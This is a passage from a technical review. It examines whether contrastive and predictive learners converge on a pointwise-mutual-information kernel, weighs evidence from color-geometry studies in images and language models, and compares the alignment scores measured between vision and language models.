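The first term pulls a context toward the token that follows it. The second prevents collapse by penalizing high scores for every token, regardless of which one follows. In this form, next-token prediction is a JEPA whose positive pairs are a text and its continuation. The paper describes these as bad views because both parts share an author's wording and style. The same proposition shows that the context vectors are determined at best up to a linear transformation, whereas the solutions of a whitened JEPA can be unique up to rotation.

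They also suggest that next-token prediction has indirect positive pairs, because training pulls two contexts with the same next token toward that token's vector. Descriptions of the same scene could become similar through long chains of shared continuations. Common words such as "the" would also connect contexts that have nothing else in common. This would explain why language models need so much text before they align with vision models.

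Balestriero and LeCun call this explanation heuristic because their theorem about bad views assumes a single encoder. Their measurements support it only partly. On Flickr captions, next-token prediction agreed with an image model about as poorly as masked-span JEPAs did. On texts from 2.16 million web images, next-token prediction had a neighbor overlap with DINOv2 of 0.071, compared with 0.053 for bad views and 0.108 for good views. The indirect pairs could explain why it scored higher than bad views, but no experiment isolates them. Neighbor overlap may also understate what a next-token model has learned, because a linear map can change the neighbors without losing any information.

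### What each objective fixes

The table assumes that training reaches the optimum and, except in the fourth row, that every pair has a finite log probability.

| Objective | What the optimum fixes | What remains free |
| --- | --- | --- |
| InfoNCE with one encoder | Similarities between inputs, equal to PMI plus a constant if inner products can match it | The constant, and a rotation of the vectors |
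| InfoNCE with two encoders | PMI between the two kinds of input, plus an offset for each anchor | The offsets, and an invertible linear map |
| Next-token prediction | The probability of each token in each context, and so the distances between contexts' output distributions | An offset for each context, and an invertible linear map |
| Next-token prediction on a finite text, with freely chosen vectors and a vanishing penalty on their lengths | The directions of the vectors, which depend on which tokens ever follow each context | A rotation |
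| Masked prediction | The probability of each hidden word given the visible ones, and so conditional PMI when training also hides pairs of words | An offset for each context, and an invertible linear map |

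## Color geometry recovered from images and text

The theory of contrastive and predictive learning doesn't establish whether real models have PMI values in their kernels, so this has to be measured. In one test, Huh and colleagues calculated a PMI table from pixel colors in photographs and asked whether it arranges those colors as human vision does. They also asked whether language models arrange color words in the same way. They report that images and text recover "roughly the *same* perceptual representation". But they judged the match by eye, and only the image half of the test uses PMI.

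### How Huh and colleagues built the layouts

The reference is CIELAB, a color space whose three coordinates give a color's lightness, its position between green and red, and its position between blue and yellow. Its designers chose the coordinates so that equal distances correspond to roughly equal perceived differences. *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo, 2026) puts the smallest noticeable difference at about 2.3 units. The RGB values that control a screen don't have this property. Pure red, green and blue are equally far apart in RGB, but in CIELAB green and blue are 259 apart, red and blue 176, and red and green 171.

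The image half uses CIFAR-10, a set of photographs that measure only 32 by 32 pixels. Huh and colleagues sampled 300,000 pairs of pixels at most four pixels apart and rounded each color to a grid in RGB. They then counted how often each pair of colors occurred, calculated the PMI, and defined

dissimilarity(A, B) = c − PMI(A, B)

where c is the largest PMI in the table, so that no dissimilarity is negative.

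Multidimensional scaling places one point for each color and moves the points until the distances between them match the table as closely as possible. Different starting positions can lead to different layouts, so Huh and colleagues ran 1,000 fits in three dimensions and kept the best.

The text experiment uses 20 color words from a study by Lindsey and Brown, in which 51 people freely named 330 color chips. Each word's reference color is the average CIELAB position of the chips people gave that name. Huh and colleagues put each word into three sentences, such as "This color is red", and averaged the resulting vectors. They did this with RoBERTa, a masked language model, and with a version of SimCSE that adds contrastive training to RoBERTa. Multidimensional scaling then turned the distances between the word vectors into layouts.

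Finally, they rotated, shifted, rescaled and, if necessary, reflected each layout to match CIELAB as closely as possible. They show the four layouts side by side but give no numerical score.

### Weighing the color study

The convergence claim predicts that two color words have the same PMI in text as the corresponding colors have in images, but Huh and colleagues measured distances between color words in trained language models, not the PMI between the words. Masked training does not guarantee that those distances follow PMI. The two text layouts also aren't independent evidence, since both models started from RoBERTa.

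No published study seems to have calculated PMI between color words directly and compared it with CIELAB or with pixel PMI. The measures could easily disagree, because writers often mention contrasting colors together. Black and white are at opposite ends of CIELAB's lightness scale, but phrases like "black and white" might give them a high PMI in text for reasons unrelated to how they look.

The image half uses PMI, but its layout isn't the geometry of a PMI kernel. If every color has the same PMI with itself, c − PMI is half the *squared* distance between two colors' vectors, but multidimensional scaling treats it as the distance itself. In the toy world under law A, the dissimilarities are 0.875 for neighbors and 1.386 for opposites. No four points fit these values exactly, and the closest fit is a flat square with sides of 0.93 and diagonals of 1.31, not the kernel's buckled square. If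 colors differ in their PMI with themselves, as common and rare colors probably do, the order of the distances can change too. The layout therefore tests whether PMI ranks pairs of colors sensibly, a weaker claim than the one about kernels.

Smooth shading may explain much of the image result. On a photographed apple, dark red fades into bright red through the shades in between, so similar reds often occur within four pixels of each other. Huh and colleagues rounded the colors to a grid and treated them as labels to remove explicit information about which are close in RGB, but the smoothness of the photographs restores that information. Colors that are close in RGB are also close in CIELAB, so any collection of smoothly shaded images should produce roughly the right local order. A better test of *perceptual* organization would be whether the layout fits CIELAB better than RGB, but Huh and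 colleagues don't report that comparison.

Shading seems to be a real regularity of the world, of the kind the PMI account says models learn, but this doesn't help the claim about different modalities. Text has no shading, so if color words end up in a similar arrangement, the cause is probably different. The color arrangements from images and text could therefore both resemble CIELAB without sharing a co-occurrence law.

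Chance alone would probably produce only a weak match with CIELAB. The alignment step adjusts seven numbers and a choice of reflection, while the layout of 20 words has 60 coordinates. The best alignment of two unrelated random layouts of that size would typically account for only about a tenth of the variance. Choosing the best of 1,000 fits doesn't favor CIELAB, because the choice depends on how well each layout matches the dissimilarities it was fitted to. Still, without a score and a comparison with shuffled colors, a reader can't tell how far the match exceeds chance.

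There may also be too few samples to estimate PMI well. A grid with eight levels per RGB channel would have 512 colors and about 131,000 possible pairs, which leaves just over two samples per pair on average. Many PMI estimates would then be very noisy, or minus infinity for pairs that never occurred. Huh and colleagues don't state their grid size or how they handled such pairs.

### Color inside language models

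The text half follows *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues, 2021), which did report scores. The paper compared language models' vectors for 18 common color words with CIELAB, using the same naming data. Its main measure, Kendall's τ, is 1 if the vectors and CIELAB rank all pairs of colors by similarity in the same order, and about 0 if the rankings are unrelated. The paper also fitted a linear map from the word vectors to CIELAB coordinates and scored it by the share of variance it explained, minus the share explained with the colors shuffled.

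| Representation | Kendall's τ with CIELAB | Linear-map score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PMI with every other word, window of 1 | 0.14 | 0.72 |
| The same, window of 2 | 0.11 | 0.70 |
| The same, window of 3 | 0.17 | 0.71 |
| fastText word vectors | 0.23 | 0.72 |
| BERT-mini | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| BERT-small | 0.11 | 0.73 |
| BERT-medium | 0.10 | 0.74 |
| BERT-base | 0.16 | 0.74 |
| BERT-large | 0.24 | 0.76 |

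A τ of 0.24 is clearly above chance but not high. Given two pairs of colors, CIELAB and BERT-large rank the same pair as more similar roughly 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The match came mainly from broad clusters, such as violet with purple, lavender and pink. The order of colors within a cluster was not consistently the same.

Larger models did better, as Huh and colleagues emphasize. However, BERT-medium scored slightly below BERT-small, and only the two largest models scored significantly above zero. The linear-map score hardly changed with size. Even the smallest model apparently contains most of the color information that a linear map can extract, and this information affects the distances between words more in the larger models.

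The first three rows are the closest thing in the literature to a test of PMI in text, but Abdou and colleagues compared each color word's list of PMI values with the whole vocabulary, rather than measuring the PMI between two color words. Two colors therefore count as similar if they occur with the same other words. Only the window of three gave a significant τ. Abdou and colleagues conclude that BERT represents color markedly better than PMI does, but the table gives the score of BERT's best layer. Averaged over layers, BERT-large scored 0.19, only slightly above the best PMI result of 0.17.

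Color words that often occur in fixed phrases, such as "Red Army" and "Black Death", matched CIELAB less well, while those that more often modify a noun matched better. Text therefore contains some information about color words that has no counterpart in images, which is a problem for the assumption that images and text share one co-occurrence law.

More recent studies have looked for a circle of hues. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, embedded color names from an online survey with an OpenAI text model. The names formed a rough loop in the order of the color wheel: red, purple, blue, green, yellow, orange and back to red. However, the researchers had first removed weakly saturated and very bright colors, names of things such as fruits and gemstones, and some outliers. Removing grays and pale shades would leave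 a hole in the middle of CIELAB too, so the order of the hues is better evidence than the loop itself.

In *Geometry of Human Perceptual Domains Emerges Transiently in LLM Representations*, Singh and Chopra (2026) gave four models color codes such as #9B081A instead of names and compared the vectors at every layer with human similarity judgments. In LLaMA-3-8B, a clear color wheel appeared in the early-middle layers and then weakened, and the other models showed broadly the same pattern. These codes contain a color's RGB values, so a model could build at least part of the wheel from the characters alone.

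A hue circle is weak evidence for PMI, because the eigenvector account also predicts rings. Karkada and colleagues mention the color wheel as something their symmetry theory might explain, but they measured months, years and US states, not colors.

Loyola and colleagues present the strongest challenge to the convergence reading. They studied six models and color descriptions in up to ten languages, using the similarity score CKA to compare the models with CIELAB and the languages with one another. On samples of 122 English descriptions, the match with CIELAB peaked at 0.20 to 0.26 in the five text-only models and fell to between 0.08 and 0.17 by the last layer. Agreement between languages was much higher, at 0.56 to 0.71 in the input layer and 0.29 to 0.56 in the last. They conclude that models converge on how people describe colors in language rather than on how colors look.

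This conclusion may be too strong, because the results depended heavily on the choice of descriptions. Those with a basic color word, such as "bright red", reached 0.31 to 0.41 at their best layer, while the rest, such as "dull teal", reached only 0.07 to 0.10. Most of the 20 words used by Huh and colleagues are of the first kind, so the two results are compatible. Loyola and colleagues also say that their CKA values are meaningful for comparing layers but not as absolute measures, so it is hard to call the match with CIELAB weak.

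Languages could also agree because their color names share words in similar ways. "Dark green" and "light green" share a word in English, and their translations usually share one too, so two languages can have similar tables of similarities even if the tables contain no information about what green looks like. Three of the five text-only models matched CIELAB best in the input layer, before processing any context, which suggests that shared words also account for much of the match with perception.

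Image models also differ in how they organize color. *Beyond Color Geometry* (2026), which tests image encoders against graded human color categories, cites earlier results in which CLIP came closest to fine-grained human similarity judgments. CLIP also learned from captions, so its color geometry does not come from image statistics alone.

### Asking models to rate colors

Some of the highest figures for color come from studies that ask a model how similar two colors are, but a model's answers can differ considerably from its internal similarities. In *Cat, Rat, Meow*, Linhardt, Neuhäuser and colleagues (2025) asked models which of two words was closer in meaning to a third. For Qwen-2.5-0.5B, a very small model, the internal vectors matched the human majority on 80% of questions, but the written answers matched on only 44%. For Qwen-2.5-7B, both figures were 79%. The test did not involve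 color, but it suggests that a rise in rating accuracy with model size needn't reflect a change in the kernel.

Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, asked three GPT models to rate the similarity of colors, pitches, loudness levels, consonants, tastes and musical timbres. For the 14 colors, GPT-4's ratings correlated at 0.89 with human ratings, and multidimensional scaling recovered the color wheel. In the other domains, the best correlation ranged from 0.92 for pitch to 0.42 for timbre. The prompt included three human ratings as examples. The color data had also been published before and could have been in the training text, although GPT-4 did just as well on pitch ratings that Marjieh and colleagues collected themselves for the study.

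GPT-4 was trained on images as well as text, so its result doesn't isolate the effect of language. But its improvement over the earlier models was no larger for color (0.15) than for pitch (0.16), which images can't convey directly. Marjieh and colleagues take this as a sign that richer text, rather than images, produced the gain.

The language of the prompt also affected how GPT-4 named the same color codes. When prompted in Russian, it divided blues into separate light and dark categories, as Russian speakers do. If color categories differ between languages, models trained on different languages may have slightly different color kernels, though a naming task doesn't measure similarity directly.

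A high correlation can hide large differences in detail. Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2023), in *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures*, tested for this with 93 colors. They collected ratings from 426 people with typical color vision and 257 with red-green color blindness. Then they removed the color labels and searched for the matching that made two tables of dissimilarities agree best, using the labels only afterward to count correct matches. The search started from 500 different settings and kept the solution with the smallest mismatch. The comparisons with the typical group were:

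| Compared with people with typical color vision | Rank correlation | Colors matched correctly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 91.4% |
| CIELAB | 0.71 | 4.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 11.8% |
| RGB | 0.60 | 5.4% |
| People with red-green color blindness | 0.57 | 7.5% |

Guessing would match about one of the 93 colors (1.1%). GPT-4 matched 85, while CIELAB matched only four despite a correlation almost as high. GPT-4 is therefore unlikely to be just calculating RGB or CIELAB distances from the color codes. The color-blind group is a useful control. GPT-4's ratings had a correlation of 0.67 with that group's, but only one color matched, which shows that the method can detect a difference in perception.

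The CIELAB row is also relevant to the study by Huh and colleagues. CIELAB distances predict fairly well which of two pairs people will call more similar, but they match the full pattern of human judgments poorly. Resemblance to CIELAB is therefore a fairly coarse test of whether a layout matches human judgments. It would be more informative to run the label-free matching on pixel PMI and on PMI between color words, with human ratings as the reference.

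These studies also raise doubts about whether text lacks direct information about color. Mukherjee, Rogers and Schloss (2024), in *Large Language Models Estimate Fine-Grained Human Color-Concept Associations*, point out that web pages contain color codes in the same files as their displayed text. A page about carrots may therefore include the exact RGB value of an orange. The researchers asked GPT-4 how strongly it associated 71 colors with each of 70 concepts, including abstract ones such as "justice". Its ratings had an average correlation of 0.67 with human ratings, compared with 0.93 between two halves of the human group. Color codes provide the link between modalities that the convergence claim requires, but agreement that depends on them is weak evidence of what a model could learn from ordinary prose.

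### What blind people learn about color

People blind from birth are arguably a better test of what ordinary language conveys, since they have never seen a color. Abdou and colleagues cite two studies of this group, Saysani and colleagues (2018) on color similarity and Kim and colleagues (2020) on the colors of objects, and say both found a striking understanding of color. Marjieh and colleagues regard their results as support for the view that people can acquire rich perceptual concepts through language alone.

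This evidence supports the idea that language carries much of the structure of color, but it doesn't favor PMI over other explanations, because a blind person can be told that orange lies between red and yellow, ask questions, and reason from the answers. Language models may depend less on such explicit statements. Abdou and colleagues found that color words matched CIELAB no better when they occurred more often in sentences like "The banana is yellow".

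In 1688 William Molyneux asked whether a person born blind who gained sight could tell shapes apart by vision alone. Huh and colleagues argue that the person couldn't do so immediately but could soon connect the new images with shapes known by touch, and they cite a 2011 study of newly sighted children that supports this. Touch doesn't convey color, so the equivalent experiment for color would measure how quickly newly sighted people connect the colors they see with what they learned about color through language.

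## Whether measured similarities match the predicted kernel

The color studies compared models with human vision. The PMI argument also implies that, in the idealized world, the standard similarity scores between models should approach their maximum. Scores between real vision and language models are much lower, but few of those models resemble the learners in the derivation.

### The predicted scores

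Suppose two learners reach the kernels

K = s₁ (PMI + c₁) and L = s₂ (PMI + c₂)

with different offsets and different positive scales, for example because they trained at different temperatures. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) first centers each table, by subtracting the average of every row and column from its entries and adding back the overall average. This removes the offset. Writing K̄ and L̄ for the centered tables, the score is

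CKA = Σ K̄(a, b) L̄(a, b) / √[ Σ K̄(a, b)² × Σ L̄(a, b)² ]

The denominator cancels the scale, so CKA equals 1. Neighbor overlap is the share of an input's k nearest neighbors that two models have in common. It also equals 1, because neither the offset nor the scale changes which inputs are nearest.

Huh and colleagues scaled every vector to length 1 before measuring distances, a common preprocessing step that can make this prediction fail. After scaling, the offset can affect which inputs are closest if inputs differ in their PMI with themselves. Suppose input a has a PMI of 1 with b and 2 with d, while b has a PMI of 2 with itself and d has a PMI of 6 with itself. After scaling, d is closer to a if the offset is 0, but b is closer if the offset is 10. Two models whose kernels differ only in the offset could therefore score below 1.

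### Neighbor overlap between vision and language models

Huh and colleagues compared models on 1,024 Wikipedia images and their captions, measuring the overlap between ten nearest neighbors at the best-matching pair of layers. Overlap was higher for language models that predicted text better, but it reached only 0.16, or fewer than two shared neighbors out of ten. They left open whether the remaining gap is noise or a sign of major differences.

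The score of 0.16 is well above chance. Gröger and colleagues prove that the expected overlap between unrelated representations of n items is k/(n − 1), which is about 0.01 here. Choosing the best of many layer pairs raises that baseline somewhat, but not to 0.16.

The distance between 0.16 and convergence is harder to judge, because the score depends on the number of images. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, measured 15 pairs of vision and language models on growing sets of photographs. With ten neighbors, the median overlap fell from 0.091 on 256 images to 0.0085 on 16,384, but rose from about 2 times chance to about 14 times. With more images, the ten nearest neighbors are closer to each image, so the score depends on finer distinctions. When the number of neighbors grew in proportion to the number of images, overlap stayed roughly stable.

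Identical kernels would score 1 at every sample size, so the fall in overlap is evidence against a shared kernel at fine scales. Overlap between copies of one language model trained from different random seeds hardly changed with the number of images, so larger samples don't automatically lower the score.

Huh and colleagues found only "a very weak trend" when they measured alignment with CKA, even between models of the same modality. They preferred neighbor overlap partly because the exact similarity between unrelated items, such as an orange and Bill Gates, may not matter. Neighbor overlap is a reasonable choice for testing the broad hypothesis, but it ignores the specific values that the PMI kernel predicts for such unrelated pairs.

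### Whether global agreement grows with model size

Raw CKA can be high for reasons unrelated to shared structure. If two representations each vary along about 200 equally strong directions, randomly pairing 1,024 images with captions gives an average CKA of about 0.20. Larger models tend to have wider layers, which can raise this baseline. They also tend to have more layers, which makes a high score more likely when taking the maximum across layers.

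Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling the captions many times and recomputing the maximum over layers each time. They took roughly the 95th percentile of these maxima as a threshold. The calibrated score is zero below the threshold, and above it

calibrated score = (raw score − threshold) / (1 − threshold)

Across 204 vision–language pairs, the correlation between CKA and the language models' capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after calibration. The correlation for neighbor overlap stayed near 0.85. A version of CKA sensitive only to short distances showed no agreement after calibration. Gröger and colleagues conclude that only neighborhoods converge, and they call this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis.

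Shi and colleagues reply that the calibration itself can remove a real trend. The threshold follows the layers with the highest chance score, which needn't be the layers that agree best. Suppose a small model has a raw maximum of 0.40 and a threshold of 0.20, and a larger one has 0.45 and 0.30. The raw score rises with size, but the calibrated score falls from 0.25 to 0.21. Shi and colleagues found this pattern in three of four families of language models. The table gives the rank correlation between model size and the maximum CKA over layers, averaged over vision models:

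| Family | Raw | Calibrated |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

When they instead compared layers fixed in advance, either halfway through each network or at its end, calibration did not reverse the CKA trend in any family. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

Their reply weakens the case against global convergence but doesn't establish that such convergence occurs. Two of the model families have only three sizes each, too few for a significant trend. The trends also depend on preprocessing. Huh and colleagues had clipped unusually large vector entries before scaling the vectors. Without clipping, the BLOOMZ trend at middle layers changed from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA and from 0.84 to −0.92 for neighbor overlap. Even the evidence for growing local agreement is therefore less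 secure than the calibrated results suggest.

### Shared neighbors at different distances

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* argues that the contrast between local and global agreement is misleading. Neighbor overlap depends only on which items are related, while CKA also depends on how strongly they are related, so the two scores differ in more than whether they are local or global. To separate these factors, the paper adds a global measure that ignores distances. It builds each model's minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the items, and counts the links that two trees share. This overlap also remains after calibration and generally grows with model size.

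The paper then gives each shared link a weight that shrinks as the two models disagree about its length. The weight is exp(−|log(D₁/D₂)|/τ), where D₁ and D₂ are the link's normalized lengths in the two models, and a smaller τ demands closer agreement. The table shows how much of the original score remains:

| τ | Shared neighbors | Shared tree links |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
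| 0.01 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

Identical kernels would keep 100% in every row. The figures for neighbors are roughly what we would expect if the two models' distances to a shared neighbor typically differed by 15 to 20%. That is a large difference relative to the toy world, where opposites are only 26% farther apart than neighbors. Agreement also increased less with model size as τ shrank, so larger models don't seem to be closing this gap.

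Shi and colleagues dispute that the tree measure is global. Every minimum spanning tree contains the link from each item to its nearest neighbor, and about 88% of the links that the vision and language models shared were of this kind. The models shared more of the remaining links than chance would predict, but this overlap showed no clear trend with model size. The finding about distances doesn't depend on whether the tree measure is global.

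If one model had learned PMI and the other an increasing function of it, a systematic stretching of distances could explain the mismatch. Shi and colleagues tested for this in 136 vision–language model pairs. They first fitted a straight line between the two models' squared distances, then allowed any curve that never decreases. At both depths they tested, the curve typically explained at most about 0.1% more of the discrepancy than the line did. The mismatch therefore involves the distances between individual pairs of items, not just the scale of the distances.

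### Low scores and the idealizations

These results are strong evidence that current vision and language models don't share a PMI kernel, but much weaker evidence that the learners in the derivation wouldn't converge to one. The language models in these comparisons learned by next-token prediction, and CLIP was the only vision model trained with a contrastive loss. Captions are also incomplete, the two modalities probably have different co-occurrence laws, and the scores often come from intermediate layers. Even if the derivation is correct, any of these departures from its assumptions could produce a low score.

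The training procedure alone can strongly affect measured similarity. Shi and colleagues trained pairs of linear autoencoders, simple networks that compress and reconstruct their input, on samples from one distribution. Without a penalty on large weights, none of 48 pairs met their standard for agreement on CKA at any finite sample size. With the penalty, pairs agreed reliably from 4,096 samples onward. Low CKA therefore doesn't imply that two learners had different data or objectives.

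Only learners that meet the assumptions could provide evidence against the PMI endpoint itself. The assumptions are one encoder, enough dimensions, a shared co-occurrence law, and PMI values that inner products can match. If the kernels of such learners converged to something else as data and capacity grew, either the derivation would be wrong or training would be failing to reach the optimum. Checking whether the loss had reached its theoretical minimum would distinguish these explanations. If training reliably fell short, the derivation would remain mathematically valid but would poorly predict the kernels of real networks.

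### Agreement on something other than PMI

High scores wouldn't establish the PMI endpoint either, since two models can agree perfectly on a different kernel. Under law A, several other kernels would also be hard to tell apart from PMI:

| Kernel | CKA with the PMI kernel | Same nearest neighbors? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PMI with another offset or temperature | 1.00 | Yes |
| PMI from a window of two steps instead of one | 0.99 | Yes |
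| Density ratio | 0.98 | Yes |
| Flat square from a whitened JEPA | 0.98 | Yes |

*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* offers an explanation of shared neighbors that doesn't need PMI. In its model, each object has a small set of attributes, and a network represents the object as a weighted sum of attribute vectors. If errors are small, objects are close when they share enough attributes. Different networks can weight the attributes differently, so they agree on neighbors but not on distances, much as the measurements suggest.

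The paper supports this model by extracting sparse features from various networks. These features often agreed better across modalities than the original vectors did. Language models and text-embedding models agreed more about common words than rare ones, which suggests that limited data accounts for some of the remaining gap. A PMI learner would show the same effect, because rare pairs give noisy estimates.

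### Testing kernels against a known law

A direct test would compare trained kernels with PMI instead of with each other. Researchers would choose co-occurrence probabilities for a few hundred events, calculate the exact PMI of every pair, and record the events in two modalities, such as pictures and strings of symbols. They would then train single-encoder contrastive learners on each modality and measure how close the learned kernels come to PMI as data and network size grow. Repeating the measurements with JEPAs and next-token predictors would show whether PMI also describes learners that the derivation doesn't cover.

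CKA would clearly distinguish the rival endpoints, PMI and the density ratio, only if the associations between events were strong. If each event on the toy ring co-occurred with itself with probability 0.24, with each neighbor with probability 0.0049, and with its opposite with probability 0.0002, the CKA between PMI and the density ratio would fall from 0.98 to 0.86. Comparing individual entries of the two tables would show the difference more clearly than CKA does.

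Shi and colleagues come close to testing whether measured similarities match the predicted kernel. They choose a similarity table K for 256 inputs and make the probability that x′ is the partner of x proportional to P(x′) e^(K(x, x′)/t), where t is the temperature. Under a balance condition, PMI then equals K/t plus a constant. They prove that, with enough data, the best InfoNCE kernel converges to K, while the best kernel for the spectral contrastive loss converges to an exponential function of K. The order of all distances eventually becomes the same under both losses, but the CKA between the two learned representations stays below 1.

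In simulations with up to 270 million examples, the two solutions didn't rank the distances among eight test inputs identically in any of 96 pairs. With 17 billion examples, they did in 94 of 96. This supports the PMI endpoint for exact solutions under a favorable law. But when Shi and colleagues trained image networks with the two losses on 500,000 images, all 64 pairs disagreed even about nearest neighbors. The true PMI between those images is unknown, so the experiment can't show which networks came closer to it.

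In *A theory of platonic representations in language models*, Doshi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on text from a known probability distribution, but predicted a different kind of representation. The text came from two artificial languages whose grammars had the same abstract rules but different surface rules. The best next-token predictor for such text infers the hidden symbols behind a sentence step by step. Doshi and colleagues assumed that successive layers hold the results of these steps, and calculated how similar the representations of a sentence and its translation should be at each layer.

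Transformers trained separately on the two languages roughly matched the predictions. Similarity was highest in the middle layers and greater for languages that shared more rules. One parameter, the rate at which used information fades, was adjusted to improve the fit. The shared structure here is a set of beliefs about hidden symbols. The theory doesn't yet cover joint-embedding learners. Calculating PMI from the same grammars would show whether it predicts the similarities as well.

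Karkada and colleagues come closest to testing the prediction on natural text, because they predicted geometry from measured word co-occurrence before comparing it with trained models. Besides months and years, they studied the 48 contiguous US states. A model in which co-occurrence depends only on the distance between two states predicts that the strongest patterns vary slowly across the map. Word embeddings and a language model both showed such patterns, though the comparison was visual.

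*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) extends the approach to hierarchies of concepts. If the density ratio of two words depends only on their distance in the hierarchy, then so do both their PMI and their entry in the bounded co-occurrence matrix that Karkada and colleagues use. Finding the hierarchy inside a model therefore wouldn't show which of the two the model had learned.

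PMI is harder to estimate for photographs because the same two images almost never occur together often enough to count. The generative estimator of Baade and colleagues could approximate PMI for pairs of image views, and researchers could compare those values with the kernels of contrastive models trained on the same views. Errors in the estimator would limit the precision of that comparison, so it would be safer to test the estimator first on artificial images drawn from a known probability distribution.
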